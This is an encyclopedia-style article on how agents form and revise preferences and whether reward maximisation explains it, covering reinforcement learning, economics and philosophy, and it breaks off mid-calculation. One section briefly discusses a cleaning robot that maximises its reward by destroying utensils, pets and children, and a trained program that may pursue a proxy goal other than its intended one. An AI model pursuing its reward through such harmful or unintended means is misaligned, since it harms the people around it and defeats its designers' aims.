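# Preference formation and intelligence: whether agents can rationally change what they want, and whether reward maximisation explains it

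## Preferences, rewards and signals

Preference formation is the process by which an agent comes to rank some options above others. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. Economists and decision theorists commonly take an agent's preferences as given and ask how well its choices serve them. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have also asked where preferences come from, whether an agent can have good reasons for changing them, and how much of intelligence consists in changing them. Much of the recent debate uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical quantity called reward.

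### Two claims

The selection claim holds that a central part of intelligence is deciding which signals to respond to, and when to override a settled preference because of a signal. A signal is any input, from the world or the body, that an agent could let affect its behaviour, and most agents receive more signals than they can act on.

The sufficiency claim is that maximising one fixed reward over the long run already accounts for such behaviour. Its defenders see no need for a priority signal, a signal beyond the reward that determines which other signals or preferences govern what the agent does. The best-known version is the "Reward is enough" hypothesis, which David Silver and three other computer scientists published in 2021. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells one of their examples. A squirrel that hides nuts in a hole uses motor control, memory, perception,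 knowledge and social intelligence, and an observer can interpret all of this as one animal's coordinated effort to keep its hunger low.

The selection claim is about what intelligence consists in, while the sufficiency claim is about what it takes to produce a certain kind of behaviour, so a person can hold either without the other. Someone who accepts both will think that selecting signals is central to intelligence and that a reward maximiser in a rich enough environment learns to do it. Someone who accepts only the sufficiency claim may judge an agent by how well it reaches a fixed aim, as one judges a chess program, and regard choosing signals as one skill among many, like a good memory.

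Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan, comes close to accepting selection while rejecting sufficiency. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that entrepreneurs, innovators and criminals often commit themselves to a course and keep to it despite new information and the reward they have accumulated so far. A defender of sufficiency could answer that a habit of not giving up may collect more reward over a lifetime than reconsidering at every setback. Glukhov anticipates something like this answer and objects that once the theorist adds enough to the entrepreneur's reward, such as a sense of calling or personal fulfilment, it becomes impossible to identify what the entrepreneur is maximising. The objection is fair when someone composes the reward afterwards to fit the behaviour, but weaker when the theorist fixes the reward in advance.

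One can also reject both claims. Someone might think that intelligence is only skill in pursuing whatever one happens to prefer, and also that animals have some old circuit, perhaps for pain, that overrides their reward-seeking without any intelligence. Such a circuit would be a priority signal, so the sufficiency claim would fail for those animals, but that failure would not support the selection claim.

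### Preference and utility

A preference ranks one option above another and guides an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* formally defines preference using a single relation, "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B for some agent, and B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. Theorists usually also require completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

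The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money indefinitely. In the encyclopedia's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and has lost 30 cents. However, transitivity only constrains her ranking at any one time, so she can have a different ranking tomorrow, provided that one is transitive too.

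If an agent's ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, one can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option always has the higher number. For simple choices only the order of the numbers matters, but for choices among gambles the distances between them matter too. Utility in this sense records a ranking but does not explain where it came from, and the agent need not have any such numbers in mind.

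Completeness is the more doubtful condition. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda, however long she reflects. Assigning each option a single number cannot represent a ranking with such gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *On the universal definition of intelligence* reports a related objection, that one number cannot capture the human reward system. Giving the agent several rewards, such as one for food and one for safety, still leaves the problem of what decides between them when they conflict. If a fixed weighting decides, the rewards reduce to one number again. If something outside the rewards decides, it looks very like a priority signal. Glukhov takes the latter view, arguing that real agents face conflicting objectives and that something outside the agent probably resolves the trade-offs.

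Preferences also differ in whether they depend on other preferences. The encyclopedia observes that nobody prefers coffee to tea as such. A customer prefers drinking coffee, and a merchant may prefer stocking it. Whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Derived preferences like these follow from other preferences together with beliefs, and they change when the beliefs do. If she learns that the wood is too wet to burn, she may take the bricks, though her wish for warmth hasn't changed. A basic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Everyone agrees that new information can and should alter derived preferences, so the hard cases for both claims concern basic ones.

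### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation takes an action and receives a reward, a single number, before the next situation arrives. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A value estimate is its learned prediction of the total future reward from a situation or an action. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses the example of a cup of coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value because it leads to the drinking. This distinction closely resembles the one between basic and derived preferences, and the resemblance explains much of reinforcement learning's appeal to philosophers.

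The quantity an agent seeks to maximise is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count now. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent with γ = 0 as concerned only with immediate reward, and one with γ near 1 as far-sighted. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 at the next step and nothing more, while another gives nothing for two steps and then 2. With γ = 0.9, the slower path is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent should take it. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 0.5, so the agent should take the quick reward. The reward function is the same in both cases, so agents that choose differently may still have the same reward function.

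Agents rarely know these sums and have to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does so by correcting each prediction in the light of the next one. Haas illustrates the idea with a weather forecast. On Monday the forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday 60%. She need not wait until Saturday to learn something, since Tuesday's forecast is already a reason to lower Monday's. In symbols, when an agent passes from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error

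δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds some fraction α of the error to its old estimate V(s).

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, applies the rule to a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth 1. At first the sound has no value for the mouse, so V(s) = 0. Suppose that nothing of interest follows the cheese, so that V(s′) = 0 as well. The error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse corrects the whole error at once (α = 1), the value of the sound goes straight from 0 to 1. If it corrects half (α = 0.5), the value rises to 0.5, after a second pairing to 0.75, and after a third to 0.875.

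If a light now precedes the sound, with no reward in between and, for simplicity, no discounting, the error for the light is 0 + 0.875 − 0. The light therefore gains value too, though cheese has never directly followed it. In this way an agent comes to respond to signals it used to ignore, without any change in its reward function. A defender of the sufficiency claim can count this as a first, modest success. But the mouse's new interest in the light is a derived preference, and the selection claim covers more than derived preferences.

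The word "fixed" in the sufficiency claim also needs qualification. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* describes the reward function as the part of the agent that captures its aims. It argues that learning cannot revise the reward function that governs it, because that function sets the standard for successful learning. This is true of the standard algorithms by construction, but it may not be true of animals, and Sripada leaves open whether humans are agents of this type. A programmer writes the reward for a program, whereas an animal's own nervous system has to turn the taste of an apple into something that functions as a reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) notes that a systematic analysis of how learning shapes that conversion was still missing, and examines two candidates, social learning and conditioned reinforcement (in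 which a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding through its pairing with a reward).

A related thesis is the reward hypothesis, which Haas takes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. It holds that whatever we mean by an agent's goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number it receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among three "dogmas" of their field. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and one can make the question precise by asking which rankings of whole sequences of situations and actions a reward can express. The hypothesis concerns what a reward can express. The sufficiency claim adds that pursuing the reward would bring about the intelligent behaviour, so it could be false even if the hypothesis were true.

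### What trains an agent and what it pursues

"Reward" has two roles in these discussions. It is a training signal, the number r that enters the update and changes the agent's estimates. It is also supposed to be the optimisation target, the quantity that the agent's learning and choice serve to increase. The distinction is easy to miss because the equations above use the same number for both.

A trained agent can pursue something other than the reward used to train it. Suppose a program learns to run mazes, receives a reward at the exit, and in every training maze the exit is beside a green door. The program would behave the same way throughout training whether it pursued the exit, green doors or the reward itself. Telling these apart would require a maze with the green door somewhere else, or a chance to get the reward without leaving the maze. Knowing that the reward trained the program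 therefore doesn't establish what the program now pursues.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case in which the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and who conveys them through reward as a learning signal. Glukhov's reply to Silver and his colleagues shows what can go wrong in this case. They expected a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness to acquire perception, memory and even the ability to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it might equally destroy the utensils, the pets and the children. The example is a good argument against careless design but a weaker one against the claim that reward maximisation is sufficient for intelligence, because a robot that got rid of every source of mess would still be maximising its reward and might need considerable intelligence to do it.

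A similar caution applies to *Reward Is Not Enough*, an online post that shares Glukhov's title. In its example, a man hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If one reward trained every part of his brain, the unpleasant result would make him less likely to open his eyes next time, and his visual system less likely to classify similar shapes as spiders. The post argues that brains avoid this by training much of perception on prediction rather than on the main reward. If that is right, a brain like ours needs more than one training signal, but it could still have a single optimisation target, since accurate perception may serve that target better than wishful perception would.

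De Font-Reaulx thinks that, for natural agents, reward's roles as training signal and as target have conflicting requirements. A training signal should be simple enough to be innate, such as the response to calories or injury. A target should be something an agent could care about for its own sake. If reward is the innate signals, then science and love are only means of triggering them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that does so. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, we have to explain how the agent acquired those goals, and explaining this by learning seems to require an earlier target.

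According to his own proposal, evidentialism, the mind tries to increase a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares the signal to the pattern of light on the retina, which is evidence of an object's distance but not the distance itself. Reflection can also supply evidence directly. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. On this view, there is no point in pressing the button, because a manufactured signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause one knows.

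On this account, the usual learning rule still leads to correct estimates if the signals are right on average, but not if they are systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose target is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. A drawback of the proposal is that it treats basic value as fixed by stipulation, so every change in what a person wants counts as a change in her estimate of that value. If she comes to care about something quite new, she has by definition only learned more about what she basically valued all along. This may be true, but her behaviour alone will seldom show it.

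### A forager short of salt

Suppose a foraging animal has always preferred sugar to salt, and has gone to the sugar whenever it found both. Then its body becomes short of salt, and the next time it finds both, it goes to the salt. What changed?

The forager's beliefs may have changed. Perhaps its only basic preference has always been to be in good condition, and its preference for sugar was derived from that. It has now learned that it is short of salt, or that salt would help, and this new belief combines with the old basic preference to produce a new choice. If so, the case is no more puzzling than that of the woman who finds that her wood is wet.

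The preferences themselves may have changed. On this description, the forager used to prefer the taste of sugar for its own sake, and now prefers the taste of salt in the same way. It need not believe anything about its body or about what salt does. A signal from the body has reordered what it wants, and this description best suits someone looking for a priority signal.

Alternatively, only the circumstances may have changed. Perhaps "sugar" and "salt" were incomplete descriptions of the options, and the forager always preferred sugar when well supplied with salt, and salt when short of it. The preference for salt would not have shown until the forager ran short. A reward function can likewise be one unchanging rule that takes the state of the body as an input, and so assigns different rewards to the same food on different days. Defenders of the sufficiency claim tend to favour this description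 because it keeps the reward function fixed while the behaviour reverses.

All three descriptions fit the fact that the forager went to the salt. They are easier to tell apart by how it came to do so. Suppose the forager had tasted salt only when it already had plenty, and relied on value estimates from that time. Those estimates would still favour sugar, and temporal-difference learning alone would correct them only after the forager had tried salt in its new condition. To go straight to the salt without first trying it in that condition, the forager would also need either a belief about what salt does or a way for its bodily state to change the value of a food it remembers. Experimenters have put rats in nearly this situation.

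## What counts as a change of preference

A person's apparent change of preference can be described in the same three ways as the forager's: as new beliefs, as a new basic preference, or as one preference that always depended on the agent's condition. If new beliefs and new circumstances explain every apparent change in what agents want, then no agent has ever overridden a basic preference, and the selection claim loses its most striking examples.

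### A diner, a forager and a convert

If you keep asking someone why she wants something, she will eventually reach a preference she can't explain by citing another, and that preference is basic. A basic preference changes when she gains, loses or reverses it.

Information can cause a basic change of preference too, so it isn't enough to ask whether the agent has learned something. Suppose a sociable man learns that a close friend has died, and he loses his taste for parties. The news caused the change, but it wasn't about parties, and nothing he already wanted made it a reason to avoid them.

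Suppose a woman always orders the same fried dish until she learns that it is bad for her heart. She wanted to stay well all along, so this is a derived change. As a rough test, the change should reverse if she loses the belief that caused it. If she finds out that the warning concerned a different dish, she should go back to her old order. If she doesn't because she no longer likes the taste, a basic preference has changed as well. Some preferences are both basic and derived. A citizen may want democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it limits corruption. If she stops believing that it does, her preference may weaken without disappearing.

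The forager is the natural example of a fixed preference that depends on circumstances. If extra salt restores its old preference for sugar, and the cycle repeats, the simplest explanation is that the animal has one rule covering both conditions. However, a bodily signal that switched a basic preference back and forth would produce the same cycle. Foresight might help to distinguish the two explanations. A forager that stores salt while it has plenty is already acting on the part of the rule that covers shortages. One that ignores salt until it runs short may have no such rule, or may only lack foresight.

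A religious convert is a harder case. Suppose a man who used to fish on Sundays joins a church and now spends them in worship. Perhaps he always wanted to live rightly and has come to believe that the church knows how. Perhaps he now wants to worship for its own sake, which he didn't before. Or perhaps he always preferred worship to fishing when bereaved, and his wife has just died. This last description is informative if the condition can be named in advance and checked against other people. If the only condition anyone can name is "having been converted", the description merely restates that he converted.

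A conversion can also change what a man wants for its own sake without changing what he does. Suppose he used to give money to the poor for their sake, and he still gives, but now because he wants to obey God and believes that God commands it. The change would show in his giving only if he came to doubt the command.

### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

The boldest case against basic change comes from an economics paper, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). It proposes that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", so that one no more argues about them than about the Rocky Mountains. This is a new reading of the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste.

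They assumed stable tastes largely for reasons of method. The assumption makes economists keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or skills to explain new behaviour, instead of stopping at a new taste and leaving the rest to psychologists.

The claim that tastes are stable is plausible only if those tastes are for something other than goods in shops. Stigler and Becker suppose that households combine goods with their own time and skills to produce "commodities", the things they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music or social distinction. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce one more unit. A person's shadow prices can change even when shop prices stay the same.

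Stigler and Becker's main example is growing fond of music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener's taste stays the same and she gets better at listening. In their account, her appreciation depends on the time she spends on music and the skill she has built up, and listening now adds to her later skill.

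Suppose, as a simplification, that an hour of listening produces S units of appreciation, where S is her skill, and that an hour of her time is worth $12. At first S = 1, so a unit costs her $12. After some years S = 2, and a unit costs $6. Appreciation is now cheaper compared with everything else she enjoys, so she consumes more of it, just as she might eat more strawberries if their price halved.

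Whether she also spends more time on music depends on the elasticity of her demand, which measures how strongly the quantity she wants responds to its price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2 to the power ε. With ε = 2, she wants four times as much appreciation, and because each hour now yields twice as much, she listens for twice as many hours. With ε = 0.5, she wants about 1.41 times as much appreciation and needs about 0.71 times as many hours. She gets more appreciation in both cases, but an observer who counted her hours would say that she had grown fonder of music in the first case and less fond of it in the second.

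The full shadow price has another term:

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now makes her more skilled. An evening of difficult quartets is partly training, and she has more years to benefit from it at 20 than at 80. Stigler and Becker therefore expect fondness to grow more strongly among the young.

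On this account, the listener's basic preference is for appreciation. Her preference for a concert over a film derives from it, and has changed because she can now get more appreciation from an hour of music. This seems right for someone who at first hears a fugue as a muddle and later learns to follow the separate voices, but it is less convincing for someone who could follow them well from the start and only later came to love them.

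Stigler and Becker reverse the argument for heroin. They suppose that the user wants euphoria, and that each dose reduces his capacity to produce it later. Euphoria therefore becomes more expensive and he consumes less of it, but if his demand is inelastic enough, he takes more and more heroin to get it. They conclude that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas people usually suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic. But heroin interferes with the nervous system, on which preferences presumably depend. To maintain that tastes are stable, one would have to show that the drug changes the user's capacity for euphoria but not his desire for it. Growing up and pregnancy raise the same difficulty, though neither is a malfunction.

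Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, applies the same approach to virtue, modelling it as a form of human capital rather than a taste. One could likewise say that years of practice have made the convert good at prayer, so he now gets more from an hour of it. That might explain why faith often deepens slowly, but it doesn't fit a sudden conversion, which leaves no time to build the skill.

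### The redescription objection

Gene Callahan complained in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes of taste by definition. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed, but Stigler and Becker call it a change in her "consumption capital".

If we treat last year's chocolate and this year's chocolate as different options, and do the same with vanilla, then she has one fixed ranking, in which last year's chocolate is above last year's vanilla and this year's vanilla is above this year's chocolate. We can do this for any sequence of choices, however erratic, by describing the options so finely that no comparison recurs. It even works for the stamp collector who paid to go round in a circle, provided that "stamp A when the alternative was C" counts as a different option from "stamp A when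 the alternative was B". Because the claim that preferences are fixed can be made to fit any sequence of choices in this way, it doesn't predict which choices someone will make.

Stigler and Becker partly concede the point. They write that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that in one sense it is trivial, since it amounts only to advice that economists apply their standard logic as widely as possible. But their account of music can be tested, so it is more than relabelling. In the simplified version above, the same elasticity governs how the listener responds when her time becomes more valuable and whether her hours of listening grow with her skill. One could estimate the elasticity from her response and use it to predict whether her hours will grow. If her demand were inelastic and her hours grew anyway, the account would be wrong about her. Stigler and Becker suggest a similar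 test for addictions. Where greater exposure leads to greater use, elastic demand should indicate a habit that builds up the person's capacity, as music does, and inelastic demand one that reduces it, as heroin does.

Tests like this depend on fixing the list of commodities beforehand. If the prediction fails and the theorist then adds social distinction to the list of things the listener wanted, the thesis survives but we learn nothing from it. It would also help to measure skill separately, perhaps by asking listeners to pick out a theme. A retired pianist who hears as much in music as ever, has plenty of time and money, and no longer cares for it would then count against stable tastes. Stigler and Becker could reply that they would keep looking for a hidden price. That is reasonable advice for economists, who can judge it by how much it helps them explain behaviour, but it is not evidence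 that the pianist's basic preferences are unchanged.

Another way to keep preferences fixed is to treat every apparent change as the result of learning. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, argue that this is a demanding condition. Learning in the standard theory follows Bayes's rule, which can never raise a probability of zero. A convert must therefore have been aware of everything that later moved him and given it some probability beforehand. Learning also rules possibilities out without restoring them, so it cannot easily explain a person whose preferences switch back and forth. Nor does it explain why someone fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects to prefer drinking once he is inside. If only his information were going to change, he would have no reason to distrust his later choice, which would serve the same wants with better knowledge.

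One could handle each of these cases by adding more, finer-grained options, but the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of them, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible. Their objections do not apply to the simple description of the forager, because a rule that depends on the state of the animal's body does not require the animal to have learned anything.

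### When a property becomes salient

Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, had already objected that the standard theory leaves out changes that come from experience and not from information. Their alternative begins with the properties of the options. At any time only some of these are motivationally salient, which means that the agent focuses on them in forming her preferences. Beneath her preferences lies what they call a weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. To compare two options, she takes the salient properties that each one has and sees which combination is higher in the weighing relation. In symbols, if M is the set of salient properties, she likes x at least as much as y when

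{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ is the weighing relation. The set M can vary from one occasion to another, but the weighing relation stays fixed.

Their example uses cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The agent's weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. She has to choose between a chocolate cake that is sweet but unhealthy and an oat cake that is healthy but not sweet.

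| Salient to her | What counts for the chocolate cake | What counts for the oat cake | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Sweet | Nothing | Chocolate |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | Oat |
| Health | Nothing | Healthy | Oat |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the chocolate cake. When health becomes salient too, she compares "sweet" with "healthy" and prefers the oat cake. She may have known all along which cake was healthy, so her reversal differs from that of the woman who learned that her dish was bad for her heart. It is closer to another of Dietrich and List's examples, in which a person who used to choose food for its rich taste chooses it for its healthiness after suffering from gallstones.

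The model rules out some patterns of choice, so it is less flexible than redescription. Suppose there is also a plain cake that is neither sweet nor healthy, and she prefers the chocolate cake to it when only sweetness is salient. According to the model, she must still prefer the chocolate cake when health becomes salient as well, because neither cake is healthy and the comparison is still between "sweet" and nothing. If she switched to the plain cake, no fixed weighing relation could fit her choices. Testing this requires independent grounds for saying what is salient to her, because otherwise a theorist could explain almost any choice by invoking a shift in salience. Dietrich and List propose to get these grounds from hypotheses about which observable situations make which properties salient.

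### Whether something stable has survived

The weighing relation looks much like a preference, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that it can be read as one. On that reading, the agent has stable basic preferences among options as she perceives them, and her perception varies. A person who sees no difference between a café latte and a flat white is indifferent between them. If she comes to notice the difference, the same underlying ranking may put one above the other. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between the two readings. The philosopher Schwarz compares their model to multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in decision analysis in which people's ultimate preferences are for combinations of attributes. If that is right, the agent's preference for the oat cake derives from her preference for healthy things over sweet ones, together with what she is attending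 to, and so was never basic.

The weighing relation stays stable, but only because the model assumes it does. Suppose a man's weighing relation ranks bitterness as worse than no bitterness. If bitterness stops being salient to him, he will stop minding it in his coffee, but no change in salience can make him seek it out. If he later comes to like coffee for its bitterness, either his weighing relation has changed or he has found some further property in the coffee, such as complexity. Dietrich and List describe how preferences follow from a weighing relation, but not how someone might exchange one weighing relation for another, as this man may have done.

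Defenders of the selection claim can also ask what makes a property salient. The model does not specify this, but Dietrich and List mention attention, emotional response and simple awareness as candidates. Whatever makes health salient to the woman choosing a cake determines which of her concerns governs the choice, much as a priority signal would. But it need not be a signal in addition to the reward, because an agent might have learned, by pursuing one fixed reward, when thinking about health leads to more reward.

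### Preferences inferred on the occasion

Each account so far has given the agent a standing ranking of options, commodities or properties. *A computational investigation of being in the world* (Srivastava, 2012), a doctoral thesis in computer science, models agents that have no such ranking. They store no values for options, but remember which option turned out best in which setting. When they have to choose, they infer from these memories which option is likely to be best now.

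The thesis applies this to an old puzzle from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner who can have salmon or steak chooses salmon. The waiter then says there are also frog legs, and the diner changes his order to steak. If he had a fixed value for each dish, the frog legs should change his order only if he wanted to eat them.

Suppose he remembers that in cheap restaurants salmon was the better dish 70% of the time and steak 30%, and that in good restaurants it was the other way round. A menu with only two dishes suggests a cheap restaurant, so he orders salmon. Frog legs suggest a good one. If p is now his probability that the restaurant is cheap, the two dishes score

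salmon: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

steak: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

Steak scores higher whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.2, for instance, it scores 0.62 and salmon 0.38.

If Srivastava is right, the diner had no stored ranking of steak and salmon that could change, so it is misleading to ask when his preference changed. His memories and his way of drawing on them stayed the same between his two orders, and only his opinion of the restaurant was different. A preference that lasts for years would be the same inference repeated from similar memories in similar settings. Someone who suddenly wants something new may have had a new experience, or may be drawing on old experiences that used to seem irrelevant.

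However, the reversal doesn't prove that the diner stores nothing. He may have a stable preference for a good dinner and treat the frog legs as evidence about the cook, in which case this is an ordinary derived change. Srivastava claims that no assignment of values to the individual dishes can explain the two orders. That is true if the dishes are described as "steak" and "salmon", but not if "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a bad one" count as different dishes, so the options can be redescribed here too. The thesis also cites recordings of monkey neurons that responded to whether a juice was the preferred one of the pair on offer. These show that some neurons register comparisons, but the monkeys could still have a lasting ranking elsewhere in the brain.

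The theory also leaves some things fixed. In its full version, agents always have the same objective, which is to choose with the least mental effort that keeps their predictions reliable. The diner's memories also include judgments, since he remembers that steak was the better dish in good restaurants. Something made it better for him at the time, perhaps a liking for well-cooked meat. He may work out his order afresh each evening and still rely on that liking, which could itself change.

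## Whether a preference can be revised for a reason

A bad illness may end someone's liking for well-cooked meat, just as his friend's death ended the sociable man's taste for parties. These events cause a basic preference to change. It is a separate question whether an agent can change one for a reason, as she might give up a belief because she has found evidence against it. The selection claim depends partly on the answer. If a signal can override a basic preference only in the way a blow to the head might, the agent shows no intelligence in responding to it, even if things turn out well.

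### Hume's challenge

People often describe a struggle between reason and passion, and praise whoever lets reason win. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), thought that this picture was confused. In terms of preferences, his challenge runs as follows:

1. Reasoning can correct beliefs, including beliefs about which means lead to which ends.
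2. A belief leads an agent to want something only in combination with a preference she already has.
3. So reasoning can give her a new preference only by deriving it from one she already has.
4. A basic preference does not derive from any other.
5. So reasoning can neither give her a new basic preference nor show that an old one is mistaken.

Hume illustrates what reasoning can do with the example of someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste delicious. If you convince them that it doesn't, the longing stops. But the longing was a preference derived from their liking for delicious things, and that liking hasn't changed.

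The argument depends heavily on premise 2. As Mattey explains in a commentary on the *Treatise*, Hume thought that reason could prevent an action only by producing an impulse against it, and that reason produces no impulses. On this view, only another inclination can oppose an inclination. Someone who refuses a second drink because she has to work tomorrow is setting one preference against another, and she has used reasoning only to work out that the drink would lead to a headache.

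Hume also held that a passion doesn't represent anything, so thirst can't be false in the way that the belief that a shop is open can be. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper about well-being, disputes this by comparing desire with other attitudes. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and admiration if its object is admirable. It would be surprising if desire alone had no such standard, and the paper proposes that to desire something is to represent it as good. If so, someone could discover that something she wanted for its own sake was not worth wanting, which would give her a reason to revise a basic preference. The standard need not be the same for everyone, since it may be fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food.

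A Humean will ask how anyone could find out that something is good except by looking at what people want. We can check whether fear of an animal is fitting by seeing whether the animal bites, but we have no equally independent check for desire. The comparison with fear makes it plausible that desires can be correct or incorrect, but it gives us no way to tell which are correct.

The step to the conclusion is also open to question. A basic preference doesn't derive from the agent's other preferences, but they may still bear on whether she should keep it. It may conflict with them, or having it may prevent her from satisfying them. Hume himself left very little room for rational criticism of preferences. *The Desire Machine* quotes his remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's "acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater. More moderate Humeans accept that desires should at least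 be coherent. For example, an agent should not want both a thing and its opposite, or want something she knows to be impossible.

### Revising for consistency

Transitivity is a requirement of this kind. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) is about how an agent should restore it when she acquires a new preference that conflicts with her old ones. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published an influential theory of belief revision in 1985. In that tradition, an agent accepts the new information, stays consistent, and gives up no more of her earlier beliefs than she needs to.

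Suppose a student prefers teaching to law and law to banking, and so, by transitivity, teaching to banking. Then she comes to prefer banking to teaching. If she keeps her other two preferences, the three form a cycle, and she is in the same position as the stamp collector who paid to go round in a circle.

Haret and Wallner stipulate that she must accept the new preference, so she has to give up at least one of the two comparisons she made directly. If she keeps teaching above law, her new order is banking, teaching, law. If she keeps law above banking, it is law, banking, teaching. Both orders are consistent, and each reverses one of her direct comparisons, so trying to change as little as possible doesn't decide between them. She could also give up both comparisons, in which case she would prefer banking to teaching and have no view about law.

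The model resolves this by also ranking the comparisons themselves. The student may have thought hard about teaching versus law but little about law versus banking. If she therefore ranks the first comparison above the second, she ends with 3, 1, 2. In general, the agent starts with the new preference and adds every old comparison that does not conflict with it. The agent then goes through the remaining comparisons in order of rank, adding each one unless it would complete a cycle. If farming (4) had been at the bottom of the student's original list, it would have stayed there, giving 3, 1, 2, 4. When comparisons are tied in rank, the agent adds all of them if they can be kept together and none of them otherwise.

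Haret and Wallner also prove the converse. Their conditions for coherent revision require, roughly, that an agent who gives up one comparison to keep another not do the opposite when she later faces the same choice. Anyone who meets these conditions revises her preferences as if she were following a ranking of comparisons, and an observer can infer the ranking from what she gives up.

The result needs a qualification, because new preferences can change which old comparisons can be kept together. Suppose an agent ranks four options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and most wants to keep 1 above 2, then 2 above 3, and then 3 above 4. If she comes to prefer 4 to 1, she keeps the first two comparisons and gives up the last. But if she also comes to prefer 3 to 1, she can't keep both of the first two, so she gives up 2 above 3. She can then keep 3 above 4, even though it was the comparison she least wanted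 to keep. Haret and Wallner therefore apply their coherence conditions only where new preferences do not interfere with one another in this way.

The case of 1, 2 and 3 does show that an old ranking, a new preference and a demand for consistency are not enough to determine a complete new ranking. Something else has to break the tie, but it need not be a signal or a judgment about what matters. One rule that Haret and Wallner describe always favours comparisons nearer the top of the old ranking, and a program could follow it without any idea of what the options were. Their theorem shows that a coherent agent's choices can be described using a second ranking, much as the choices of an agent with complete and transitive preferences can be described using utilities. It does not establish that the agent has this second ranking in mind.

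The model also leaves open whether the student was right to start preferring banking. Haret and Wallner connect their approach with Amartya Sen's suggestion that people can rank their own preferences, for example by putting a moral commitment above a private wish. But they take the authority of the new preference for granted, and say they want to ensure a coherent choice, whether or not it is the right one. They do not explain where the ranking of comparisons comes from, or how the student might revise it. Each initial order has its own ranking of comparisons, so once she has moved to 3, 1, 2, a quite different ranking could guide her next revision. A further ranking could govern these changes, but we could then ask what governs that one. The idea of a reward that selects other rewards faces a similar regress.

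### Bradley's model

The philosopher Richard Bradley gives the agent more information. In his Bayesian model, she has a probability for each proposition and also a desirability, which is a number for how much she wants it to be true. Suppose the student began with desirabilities of 3 for teaching, 2 for law and 1 for banking. She might come to prefer banking to teaching because banking has risen to 4, which makes her order banking, teaching, law. Or teaching might have fallen to 0, which makes it law, banking, teaching. The desirabilities determine which order results without a ranking of comparisons, but only if she can tell which of them has changed.

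The model's main use is to work out how a change in one attitude should affect others. Suppose she has offers from a bank and a school, and cares only about whether she will live in a city or a village. The bank would place her in a city with probability 0.9, and the school with probability 0.2. At first she gives city life a desirability of 10 and village life 0, so the bank scores 9 and the school 2. After a summer in the country, city life falls to 2 and village life rises to 8. The new scores are

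bank: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6

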